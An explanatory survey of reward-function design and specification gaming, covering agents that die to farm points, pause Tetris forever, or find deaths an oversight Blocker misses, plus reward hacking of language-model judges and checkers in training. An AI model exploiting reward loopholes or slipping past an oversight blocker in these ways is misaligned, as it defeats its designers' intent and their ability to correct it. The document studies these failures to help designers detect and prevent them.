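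The test used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. People had recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. The agent failed completely with the always-positive reward and no score for the final state, but quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations with the repair. The paper gives these results as curves.

The added state is the same however the episode ends, because the agent's other measurements are all set to zero there. If a task can end in either success or a crash, r(end) is the same for both, so the discriminator has to distinguish them using the last step before the end.

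### The game that never ended

An agent that avoids ending an episode can fail as badly as one that ends it as soon as possible. The best-known example is a program that Tom Murphy wrote in 2013 to play Nintendo games, though it didn't use reinforcement learning. It studied a recording of a person playing, worked out which numbers in the game's memory tended to go up, and searched for button presses that raised them. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly, then paused the game just before the pile reached the top and never resumed.

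Losing would have lowered the numbers the program was built to increase, while pausing left them unchanged. Because there was no penalty for waiting, the program could put off the loss forever by staying paused.

A step penalty that kept running during the pause would have changed this. In a lost position no prize can be won, so V is zero, and the program must choose between a penalty of cT for staying paused and a penalty of P for losing. The best policy is to pause if cT is smaller and to lose at once if it is larger. No setting of the two penalties makes the program play well from a lost position. It would have needed a reward for good play earlier in the game.

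### Dying to repeat a level

In the cases so far, death ended the agent's rewards as well as its losses. But many games give the player several lives, and after losing one, play continues from an earlier point, so death can be one step of a reward loop.

In the Atari game Road Runner, the agent plays a bird that earns points by eating seed and knocking out the Coyote that chases it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a trick that earlier researchers had already reported. The agent dies at a precise moment and so has to repeat part of the first level, where it earns more than it would on the second.

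Dying is better for the agent when the points from replaying that stretch, minus the value of the lost life, exceed the points from spending the same time on the second level. The second level takes a long time to master, so for most of training the agent would earn few points there. The lost life is also worth little if losing it deducts no points. A spare life only allows more play at the end of the game, and this agent's discount factor of 0.99 reduces the value of points that far away to almost nothing.

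A person would soon learn the second level and earn more there. Saunders and colleagues call the trick a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy make it worse, although a very different policy would be better. The agent resembles the one in Bank Heist that kept taking the same bonus, except that this agent has to die to get back to the bonus.

### A human hand on the controls

Saunders and colleagues used Road Runner to test whether people could keep an agent from ever doing something unacceptable. They counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe. For the first four and a half hours of training, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down version of the game. When the agent chose an action that would get it killed, the researcher replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty.

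The team then trained a network, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. The Blocker replaced the overseer for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed.

The first Blocker worked for about 16 million frames. Then the death rate climbed almost to its level without oversight. The agent had found another way to die, by running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The Blocker did not block this because hardly any of its training examples resembled it.

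The researchers went back to the 20,000 frames that the overseer had labelled, spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes, and trained the Blocker again.

| Oversight | Deaths per frame on the first level |
|---|---|
| None | 0.005 |
| First Blocker | 0.002 |
| Corrected Blocker | 0.0001 |

The corrected Blocker cut deaths in Road Runner from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but the aim had been zero. It did prevent every catastrophe in two other games, where the catastrophes were simpler. It fell short in Road Runner partly because deaths that the Blocker missed earned the agent reward, so the agent's random exploration amounted to a search for them.

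The same experiment also tested the obvious remedy of making P very large. Some agents received a penalty for each death, but nobody blocked the fatal action. In Road Runner, the penalty was 15,000 points larger than the best score an agent had achieved, so the points from replaying the first level could not make up for a death. These agents died much less often than those with no oversight, but they never stopped dying entirely.

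Saunders and colleagues traced the cause in Pong, where they had declared the bottom of the screen off limits. An agent that had learned to avoid this zone still tried to enter it about once in 80 episodes. When they froze its network so that it could no longer learn, the rate fell to about once in 330 episodes, and to zero if the agent also always took the action it rated highest. Further training was evidently making the agent forget. Once the agent avoids the zone, it stops receiving examples of the penalty, so its estimate for the forbidden action drifts as the network adjusts to other things. The probability of taking that action sometimes rose from one in a billion to 30%.

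They did not repeat this test in Road Runner, so forgetting is only the likely explanation for the deaths there. Either way, an agent can keep dying even when the penalty satisfies the inequality by a wide margin. The inequality determines which policy is best, but a network that keeps changing may not stay at it.

Human oversight also took a lot of time. In Pong, the overseer needed 0.8 seconds per observation and had to see 120 attempted catastrophes. The agent attempted one in every 166 observations, so this took about four hours. If the agent had already been careful, with one attempt in every 100,000 observations, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

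### The jump in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, chased by enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train agents to play Q*bert and seven other Atari games. The method makes 798 copies of a network, randomly changes each one and has each play the game. It then averages the 50 highest-scoring copies, giving more weight to the better ones, to make the next network.

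One Q*bert agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but the points for the enemy were enough to earn an extra one, so it could do this over and over.

Each round therefore left the agent with a higher score and as many lives as before, even though it died along the way. This is a reward loop in the strict sense. The Road Runner agent, by contrast, used up its lives.

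Two training choices made the trick easier to find. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let each episode run through several lives because they wanted the agents to be able to learn strategies that span more than one life. Their method also ranks whole games by final score, without discounting, so the loss of a life and the points for the enemy a moment later count together.

If training had ended the episode at the first lost life, the jump would have earned nothing, since the enemy dies after the agent does. Saunders and colleagues set up their Space Invaders agent this way. The same setting would have removed the gain from dying in Road Runner, because the points from replaying the level would have belonged to the next episode. But it also makes death a way to end the episode, so it is safe only if the agent does not lose points while alive. In most Atari games the score only goes up, so the setting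 does little harm beyond ruling out legitimate strategies that sacrifice a life.

It is hard to tell how effective the trick was, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe it from a video and don't say which of their Q*bert scores belongs to it. Another of their agents found a bug in the game that brought it close to a million points, but only in some of its games. The highest average score in their results probably comes from that bug rather than the trick.

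Other deaths in the same study brought the agents no benefit. In Seaquest, most agents dived to the bottom of the sea, fired left and right, and soon ran out of oxygen. They scored much better than random play but had not learned to come up for air. A video of an agent dying repeatedly is not enough to show whether the agent benefits from dying or has failed to avoid it. Telling the two apart requires comparing the return with and without the death.

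### An ideal agent and the sign of its rewards

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) examine whether a perfect agent would choose to die, as some imperfect trained agents do. Their agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run. At each step it receives an observation and a reward and then acts, and death means that it never receives the next observation.

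The agent's model assigns a probability to every possible next observation. These probabilities normally add up to 1, but Martin and colleagues allow a smaller total and treat the shortfall as the chance of dying. If the total is 0.9, the agent has a 10% chance of dying before the next observation.

They prove that this is equivalent to the agent entering a state it can never leave and receiving a reward of zero forever. Nobody has to write the zero into the reward function, because the return is a sum over the futures that the agent might observe, and a future it doesn't observe adds nothing.

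Two theorems follow for an agent that already knows its environment, because death is worth exactly zero. If rewards are never negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided that some other action is worth more than zero. If rewards are always negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available, since every other action is worth less than zero.

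Adding the same number to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged if the agent cannot die, but can change it if the agent can. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 points on every step for as long as it lives. Subtracting 1 from each reward gives −0.5 per step, and in a world without death this lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. If the agent can die, the value of being dead stays at zero because no rewards follow, so death changes from the worst outcome to the best.

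These are the extreme cases of the condition cT − V > P, with a death penalty of zero. The left-hand side is always positive when every reward is negative, because V is then zero, and never positive when no reward is negative, because c is then zero. The theorems don't cover agents that receive both positive and negative rewards, as most robots and game players do, so for those one has to calculate whether the condition holds.

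An ideal agent that has to learn about its environment, by contrast, compares possible environments by how well each one predicted what it has seen, and it never sees itself die. Each dangerous step it survives is therefore evidence for an environment that is otherwise identical but safe. If every step carries a 10% risk of death, then after the agent survives 20 steps, the odds of the dangerous environment against the safe one fall to about an eighth of their original value. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent's estimate of the risk on the path it follows shrinks towards zero, even if the risk is real.

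Agents in games and simulators can learn from dying because the simulator restarts them and the training algorithm keeps a record of the fatal episode and its return. A robot can learn from that record that falling loses it little reward. An agent with only one life could not learn to prefer death by dying, though it could have that preference from the start if it knew how to die.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safety device. Such an agent would destroy itself once it was able to, before it could grow more dangerous. They add that the agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a safe way to die would be a considerable design problem. The theorem applies when certain death is one action away. If death is farther off, the agent gains from whatever brings it closer, and the rewards do not limit the damage it does to other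 things on the way.

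## Why do some agents damage their own bodies or vehicles?

An agent can damage itself and keep operating. The boat in CoastRunners kept scoring while on fire, and a robot can keep walking while its gears wear out. Such damage often doesn't lower the agent's return, as with the vacuum cleaner's ruined brush, and many simulators don't model it.

### Bodies that never wear out

Most walking robots now learn in simulation, where they can fall thousands of times without needing repairs. Every episode starts with an undamaged body. Joints loosen and motors heat up only if someone programs the simulation to model those effects, and the designer sets the penalty for a collision.

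A policy that works in simulation can overheat the motors of a real robot. *FALCON* (2025) describes a humanoid robot trained to walk while carrying or pulling loads. The real robot's motors quickly overheated, especially at the wrists, which made it hard to carry more than 2 kilograms per arm. The same policy carried more than 3 kilograms per arm in a simulator that limited the torque (twisting force) at each joint but not the temperature. A torque limit restricts how hard a motor works at any moment, but heat builds up over time. Pulling a cart caused less trouble because it needed only short bursts of effort.

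### The soccer robots' knees

Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to play one-against-one soccer with small humanoid robots. Their paper, *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, appeared in *Science Robotics* in 2024. The robots were 51 centimetres tall, weighed 3.5 kilograms and had 20 motorised joints. The agent learned in the MuJoCo physics simulator and then controlled the real robots without further training.

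Many of the early policies walked and kicked so hard that they broke the robots' knees. Each time a foot hit the ground or the ball, the impact stressed the knee joint, and the gears often failed.

The simulator could not have taught the agent to avoid damaging its knees, because simulated knees never broke. The agent practiced the soccer skill for 580 simulated days without any wear on them. Adding gradual wear to the simulator might not have helped. The agent took 40 actions per second with a discount factor of 0.99, so a loss ten seconds away counted for about 2% of its full value and a loss a minute away for practically nothing. Episodes also lasted at most 50 seconds, so a gear that failed after an hour of play would have had no effect on the return.

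Haarnoja and colleagues therefore added a penalty for torque at the knees. It counts only peaks above 5 newton metres and has a weight of 0.01. The simulated motors could produce at most 4.1 newton metres, so the penalty seems to target external shocks rather than torque from the motors.

For comparison, the agent earned 0.1 points per time step for each metre per second of forward speed, and 1,000 points for a goal. Suppose a harder-hitting gait is 0.1 metres per second faster but loads a knee 10 newton metres above the threshold once every ten time steps (both figures are invented). Over those ten steps, the agent gains an extra 0.1 points for speed and loses 0.1 to the penalty, so the faster gait no longer earns more. A kick that exceeds the threshold by 50 newton metres for one time step loses 0.5 points. Without discounting, the kick would still be worthwhile if it raised the chance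 of a goal by more than 0.05 percentage points. The penalty should therefore soften the gait much more than the kick.

Haarnoja and colleagues report that, with this penalty and a bonus for staying upright, the policies "rarely broke knee gears". They give no count of broken gears before or after, and they did not train agents without the penalty for comparison, because they considered it necessary for the real robots. Their account is credible, since they had to repair the robots, but it doesn't show how large the effect was or how much of it came from the penalty alone.

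The penalty evidently didn't make the robots move cautiously. They walked at 0.57 metres per second, compared with 0.20 for the hand-written controller, by leaning forward, pushing off from the edges of their feet and landing on their heels.

It also protected only the knees. The hip joints still worked loose, so the robots' performance fell quickly and they needed regular maintenance. The researchers dealt with some other damage by changing the hardware, altering the hips to spread the load, fitting bumpers to the torso, and replacing the hook-shaped forearms, which sometimes caught on the robot's own cables.

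### Penalties for torque, energy and heat

Many reward functions for robots include a torque penalty. *Humanoid SRL* (2026), which adds extra limbs to a humanoid, measures the torque at each joint as a fraction of that joint's limit and subtracts 0.25 times the square of that fraction from the reward. A joint at its limit therefore reduces the reward by 0.25 points per step, and a joint at half its limit reduces it by about 0.06. The agent can earn up to 3 points per step for matching the joint positions of a reference motion, so overloading one joint may still increase the total reward if it improves the match.

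Penalizing squared torque makes sense because it tracks motor heat. In an ordinary electric motor, torque is proportional to current, and heat is proportional to current squared. But adding up the squared torques gives one joint at full load the same penalty as four joints at half load, although the single joint is much more likely to overheat. A penalty on mechanical energy can miss overheating altogether. Mechanical power is torque multiplied by speed, so an arm holding a weight motionless uses no mechanical power, even as its motors heat up.

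*Comparative Study on Agility, Efficiency, and Impact Absorption of Bipedal Robots* (2026) describes a policy that sometimes settled into unrealistic postures with excessive, sustained torque at particular joints. The researchers added a penalty for each motor, based on its safety margin h:

penalty = 10 × max(0, −(rate of change of h + h/τ))

The penalty is zero as long as the margin h shrinks no faster than h/τ, where τ is a time constant. In an invented example with τ at 5 seconds, a motor with a margin of 10 units can lose up to 2 units per second without penalty, and one with a margin of 1 unit can lose only 0.2. The agent can therefore use a motor hard for a moment but is penalised for keeping it under heavy load. The researchers chose the motors' thresholds by trial rather than from detailed measurements of heat.

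Tests on a real robot can show which joint needs protection. In *Brace Yourself* (2026), a humanoid supports itself with one arm while pushing with the other. In early tests, the shoulder motor that swings the arm was always the first to approach its temperature limit, so the researchers added a penalty for torque use.

Simulating motor heat may not teach a policy to protect its motors. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (2026) simulates motors that weaken as they warm up. The policy cannot observe the weakening directly and has to keep running despite it. The researchers wanted the robot to cope with hot motors, and state that this part of the training was not meant to reduce heat.

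Falls need their own penalties, especially where a robot could gain by falling on purpose. *SafeFall* (2025) trains a humanoid to fall with as little damage as possible. Its reward function penalizes impacts, excessive torque and forces that strain the joints, and accounts for how fragile each component is.

Strict penalties can also stop a robot from learning its task. When *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) applied all its penalties from the start, the robot never learned to stand up. It succeeded when it first found a way to get up and then, in a second stage of training, learned to do so more smoothly and safely. Haarnoja and colleagues had similar trouble when they trained agents on the full soccer game without first teaching them separate skills. Agents penalized for lying on the ground learned to get up and stand still, while those rewarded only for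 the score stayed down, rolled to the ball and knocked it into the goal with a leg.

### The vacuum cleaner that drove backwards

A penalty for damage also works only if something detects the damage. In a well-known anecdote, the owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, connected it to a neural network, rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back.

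*Specification Gaming Examples*, a list of such cases, credits the story to a tweet by the user Custard Smingleigh. No paper describes it, and the tweet doesn't mention any damage to the machine or the furniture.

The mechanism is plausible, though. Suppose the machine earns one point per second for moving at full speed, loses five points for each bump its sensors register, and hits something six times a minute. If the bumps hardly slow it down, it earns about 30 points a minute going forwards and 60 going backwards, because the sensors don't register bumps at the rear.

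The same list includes a case in which the harm itself was rewarded. In a game that simulates evolution, creatures gained energy by suffocating themselves, and the programmer had to remove this survival strategy. The creatures evolved the strategy rather than learning it through reinforcement learning, and the entry comes from the programmer's development blog.

### How reward functions price a crash

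Damage to cars is easier to compare with what people accept. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. Nine of the ten gave enough information to calculate the value of a crash under their reward functions.

Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return to a car that drove well until it crashed halfway to its destination than to a car that stayed parked. Almost anyone would rank parking above the crash, and the third drive compared, in which the car arrives safely, above both.

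One of the seven reward functions was published with CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives the car a point for each metre of progress and 0.05 points for each kilometre per hour of added speed. It deducts 2 points for moving fully into the wrong lane and 0.00002 points for a total wreck, which is as much as the car earns by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. On a one-kilometre route, a car that moves into the wrong lane and crashes halfway at 60 kilometres an hour earns about 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points, while a parked car earns nothing.

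A car still scores more by arriving safely than by crashing, since a safe arrival earns 1,003 points. A car that crashes halfway loses the points for the rest of the route, but this loss shrinks as the car gets closer to its destination. A crash ten metres before the end would lose only about 12 points.

The other two reward functions ranked the three drives correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk of crashing each one allows. They looked for the indifference point, the chance of a safe arrival at which driving and staying parked have the same average return. Above that chance, driving has the higher average return.

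One of the two came from a study of cars crossing intersections. The car loses 0.01 points per step, with five steps per second. It loses 10 points for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes four seconds and that a parked car waits until the 20-second time limit.

| Drive | Steps | Points for time | Points for outcome | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
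| Safe crossing | 20 | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway | 10 | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Parked | 100 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

If p is the chance of a safe crossing, the two choices are equal when

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 9.1 ÷ 10.9, or about 0.835. The reward function therefore favours driving even if the car crashes in almost one attempt out of six.

To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted the probability into a distance. At the indifference point there are p ÷ (1 − p), or about 5.06, safe crossings for every crash, and a crashed attempt covers half a crossing. Each crossing is about 0.02 kilometres long, so the car travels 5.56 × 0.02, or about 0.11 kilometres, per collision. Under this reward function, driving therefore scores higher than staying parked as long as the car averages more than about 110 metres between collisions.

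The more cautious of the two functions required only about one kilometre of driving between collisions. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the collision rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the drunk teenager's.

The estimate implies that the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 kilometres, or 100,000 crossings, per collision. To be that strict, the intersection reward function would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 points instead of 10.

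These calculations are rough because Knox and colleagues had to assume many of the speeds and route lengths and left out discounting, which most of the original studies used in training. One of the seven functions that preferred a crash to parking was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But the gap between these functions and human drivers is so large that more accurate assumptions would be unlikely to close it.

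The method tests how a reward function ranks outcomes, not how often a trained car crashes. Designers may not notice a bad ranking if the cars drive acceptably in the designers' simulator. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward function by trial and error until they liked the resulting behaviour.

A realistic collision penalty might teach an untrained agent to stay parked. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that gradually rises to its full value. Later, the two-stage training of the robots that learned to get up took a similar approach.

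Reward functions for driving can also omit slower damage. Knox and colleagues list fuel consumption and vehicle wear among the things such a function might need to include, but none of the ten functions they describe in detail has a term for either.

### The whisky and the gold

An agent can also damage its own ability to choose its actions. Leike and colleagues built a small grid world in which the agent loses 1 point per step and earns 50 points for reaching a piece of gold, which ends the episode. On the way, it can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points, but it then takes a random action 90% of the time.

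In an example with invented distances, the gold is five steps away if the agent walks through the whisky and seven steps away if it walks around it. Going around earns 50 − 7 = 43 points. Drinking the whisky would earn 55 − 5 = 50 if the agent could then walk straight to the gold, but a drunk agent can't walk straight. If it takes 40 steps to reach the gold, it earns 55 − 40 = 15.

Whether an agent learns to avoid the whisky depends on how it estimates the value of drinking. Q-learning updates its estimate using the best action available in the next state, whether or not the agent takes it, so it values the whisky as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. Leike and colleagues call such algorithms off-policy because they learn about the best policy rather than the one the agent is following. Sarsa, the algorithm that trained the bicycle agent, is on-policy. It uses the action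 the agent takes next, which is usually random after the whisky, so it learns that drinking leads to a poor result.

Rainbow, one of the two algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested, can be fully off-policy or partly on-policy. The fully off-policy version looks one step ahead and then assumes that the agent will act perfectly. When Rainbow looked three steps ahead, its estimates included some of the stumbling, and it quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Leike and colleagues used the one-step version in their experiments to avoid this on-policy behaviour. The other algorithm, A2C, is on-policy.

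Q-learning goes wrong here because its estimates assume that the agent can still carry out the actions it chooses. The reward function already penalises the impairment, since every wasted step loses a point, so the cause differs from that of the broken knees.

The size of the grid also matters. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) rebuilt the task on a four-by-two grid instead of a six-by-three one. Moving randomly around such a small grid wastes few steps, so the researchers biased the random moves away from the gold to make drinking waste more of them.

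*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* gave the original task to four language models without training them on it or explaining the rewards. Their average scores ranged from 43.8 to 47.9, and the paper describes the task as nearly solved. But GPT-5-mini's score of 47.9 is above the paper's estimated maximum of about 45, which an agent that avoids the whisky should not be able to beat. GPT-5-mini may therefore sometimes have drunk the whisky and still reached the gold quickly. If so, its high score doesn't show that it learned to protect its own judgement.

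## Can designers find and close the gaps?

Most designers look for faults in a reward function by training an agent, watching what it does and changing the numbers. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people work on a reward function.

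### Thirty practitioners and a hungry agent

The participants came from four American research universities, and more than half were doctoral students. Each had an hour to train an agent on Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while it is thirsty. On every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The intended task is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible.

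The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct reward function would have given one point for every step without hunger and nothing otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants shaped the reward, for example by also giving the agent points for not being thirsty. Of the 30 participants, 16 (53%) submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task, meaning that its best policy did worse at the task in at least one layout of the grid.

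One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for being both. The participant thought thirst was worse than hunger, so they gave 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever.

A rough calculation shows why, assuming the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller of the study's two grids. An agent that keeps drinking is thirsty on about one step in ten, so it averages 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 points per step. A successful trip to the food consists of nine steps of walking at 0.3 points each, about nine steps of eating at 1, one step at −0.35 when thirst returns, and nine steps back at −1. That totals 2.35 points over 28 steps, or about 0.08 per step. The agent also becomes thirsty before it reaches the food on about 61% of trips, which lowers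 the average further.

Each of the four numbers is a reasonable rating of a single state, and the fault appears only when the agent adds them up over time. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the participants chose numbers by comparing how good the states were, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions led to the right behaviour, but only 14 did when food and water were as far apart as possible. A designer who tested only the easy layout could therefore see an agent behave correctly and miss the fault in its reward function.

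Many participants also fitted their reward function to a particular algorithm. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. They retrained agents on every version with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a rejected version did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. One person's rejected version gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode, averaged over training, while the submitted version gave 0.2. But the threshold for "clearly better" was only four extra steps per episode, so the 68% includes some modest differences.

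In a separate experiment, they ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). Training one agent successfully is therefore weak evidence that the reward function is sound, since the same function may fail under other settings.

The participants worked for only an hour on one toy task, and the prize went to the best-performing agents rather than the most correct reward functions. Still, they had only four numbers to choose, far fewer decisions than designing a reward for a walking robot or a car requires.

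### When a language model writes the reward

Language models can now write reward functions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes experiments in which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote extra rewards for agents in small grid worlds. In one task, DoorKey, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One of the model's reward functions gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward, so fifty steps were worth as much as the maximum reward for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task about 5% of the time.

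As a remedy, the researchers trained an agent briefly, checked for warning signs, and asked the model to revise its reward function, up to three times. One check flagged cases where the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time. The table gives success rates over ten training runs.

| Task | No extra reward | Model's first attempt | After revision | Written by people |
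|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

The revisions helped greatly on two of these tasks, but on LavaGap the agent did best with no extra reward. The alarm could also do harm. When the researchers switched it off for KeyCorridor, success rose from 71% to 100%, although each figure comes from only three runs. An agent that is making progress early in training collects bonuses before it first succeeds, so for a while it can look like one that has found a loop.

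Much of the benefit seems to come from telling the model which faults to avoid. In a later experiment, Haiku 4.5, Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro received a full description of the environment and a list of common faults before their first attempt. Further revision then produced no reliable gain in any of the six tests, after correction for multiple comparisons.

The alarm would have caught the circling bicycle, which collected many bonuses but seldom reached its destination. But it works only where the designers have a separate measure of success. It would also have missed the soccer robots' broken knees, because the robots were scoring goals.

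### Checking a reward before training

Designers can also test a reward function without training an agent on it, by comparing its ranking of example episodes with a person's. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the agreement into a score. In the simplest case, with no ties, they count the pairs of episodes that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divide by the total number of pairs. The score runs from −1 to 1.

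Their example resembles the test that Knox and colleagues applied to reward functions for cars. A safe drive earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 50. A car that arrives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so it ranks above the parked car. Most people would rank the parked car higher. The four options make six pairs. The reward function's ranking and most people's ranking agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

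In a trial on Hungry-Thirsty, 11 practitioners had to choose the better of two reward functions. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions and 93% of the time when they also saw scores based on a ranking of 12 episodes. The researchers had computed that ranking from the true task measure, so it was in effect a perfect expert's ranking. The comparison also leaves out the time a real expert would need to rank the episodes.

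A score reflects only the behaviour in the examples. Suppose a designer had checked the bicycle's one-sided bonus against a fall at the start, a ride that covered half the distance and a ride that reached the goal. The bonus ranks those three correctly, so it would get a perfect score. A six-kilometre ride in circles earns about 1,900c, nearly twice as much as the direct ride, but the score would fall only if the designer had included that ride among the examples. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting varied examples from partly trained agents, which might happen to include a circling ride.

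When a program, or checker, assigns the reward, designers can test it for gaps. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, which means giving the checker many unusual inputs to see which ones it wrongly accepts. A checker for code may run only the tests that the model can see, or accept a printed answer as proof that the code works. Either defect lets faulty code earn a reward, and fuzzing can reveal the defect before a model learns to exploit it.

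Ordinary accuracy tests can miss these gaps. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a language model that was trained to check answers to maths problems and did well on a fixed set of test answers. When researchers used it to reward another model, its scores began to diverge from those of a stronger judge after about 450 rounds of training. The second model's real accuracy then fell and training collapsed. This did not happen with an untrained version of the same checker or with a simple rule-based one.

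Training searches for whatever the checker accepts, so it can exploit flaws that a fixed test set of ordinary mistakes doesn't reveal. But a flaw does no damage if the model being trained never produces the kind of answer that triggers it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) therefore measured, before training, how often a language-model judge wrongly accepted each type of bad answer and how often the model wrote such answers. A score based on both measurements ranked a flaw that training later exploited above one that it didn't 97% of the time. The judge's error rate for each flaw did so 94% of the time on its own, while its overall accuracy did so only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance.

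Some developers now check for reward hacks both before and during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's account of training language models, describes agents that repeatedly try to cheat in each training environment so that engineers can fix it before training begins. During training, a grader gives zero reward to any attempt it confirms as a hack. The developer reports that such attempts stayed below 2% of all attempts. That figure includes only hacks the grader recognised, and the developer concedes that training may uncover shortcuts the earlier search missed.

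### A penalty for every fault

Once designers know about a fault, the obvious repair is to penalise it. *SpecRL* (2026) does this when training a language model to write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do. An automatic checker tests whether the program satisfies them. The statement "true" holds for every program, so it passes the check while specifying nothing, and it could otherwise receive a higher reward than a genuine attempt that fails. The designers foresaw this and gave such empty statements a reward of zero.

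A penalty like this removes the gain from one fault but leaves the other faults in place. In four of the runs for *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, researchers blocked one of the judge's flaws with a rule, and training exploited another instead. Measurements taken beforehand correctly predicted the replacement in three of those four runs, so designers can sometimes tell which fault they will have to deal with next.

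Penalties also add up. Suppose a beginner robot needs 100 steps to reach a prize of 10 points, and that falling over ends the episode without a penalty. The designer deducts 0.06 points per step for jerky movement, which a beginner can't yet avoid. The trip still earns 10 − 6 = 4 points. Later the designer deducts another 0.06 per step for noise. The trip now loses 2 points, so the robot scores higher by falling over at once. Either penalty alone would have been harmless, so a designer who tests each one separately will miss the problem.

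Designers can also penalise repetition in general, before a particular loop appears. Wagner, Arndt and colleagues (2023), in *Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning*, deduct one point each time the agent repeats an action in a state where it has already taken that action during the episode. They apply the penalty to the step just before the repetition. In the grid worlds with the one-sided bonus, this rule would deduct about six points for each repeat of the smallest loop, which earned at most 0.118.

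Wagner and colleagues designed the rule to make agents explore, and they report that their agents learned several grid and dungeon games from less experience than rival methods needed. They did not test it on agents that already had a rewarding loop. The rule would be hard to apply to a bicycle, whose position and lean never repeat exactly, so the designer would have to decide how similar two moments must be to count as the same. It would also penalise a boat for sailing laps of a race.

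### Paying for progress only once

A reward loop needs a reward that the agent can collect again, so rewarding the agent only when it sets a new record removes the loop. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) tested this in *BAMDP Shaping* on Mountain Car. A car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on one side. It must first drive up the opposite slope to build momentum. The agent loses a point on each step, and an episode ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps.

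Rewarding the car for its distance from the bottom of the valley seems sensible, since it has to get high up both slopes. Lidayan and colleagues tried three versions of this bonus, with ten training runs for each.

| Bonus | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Current distance from the bottom, paid on every step | To avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus |
| Potential-based bonus on the current distance | No faster than without a bonus |
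| Bonus for raising the greatest distance so far | To reach the flag sooner |

The first bonus helped early in training by getting the car farther up the slopes. But the agent stopped receiving the bonus once it reached the flag. The agent gains by avoiding the flag only if the bonus averages more than the one point it loses per step. A smaller bonus might therefore have been safe, though it would have given the agent less guidance.

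The potential-based bonus left the best policy unchanged, as the theorem guarantees, but it didn't help. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the car lost the bonus again each time it rolled back down, which it has to do to succeed in this task. The third bonus depended on a record, which doesn't fall when the car rolls back, so it never penalised the run-up.

The researchers prove that a bonus of this kind stops distorting the best policy in the long run if its potential has an upper limit and never decreases during training. Because the record has a limit, eventually no policy can gain more than a negligible amount by raising it. In Mountain Car the limit is the width of the valley. They also smoothed the record, because an agent sometimes goes unusually far by luck before it can do so reliably.

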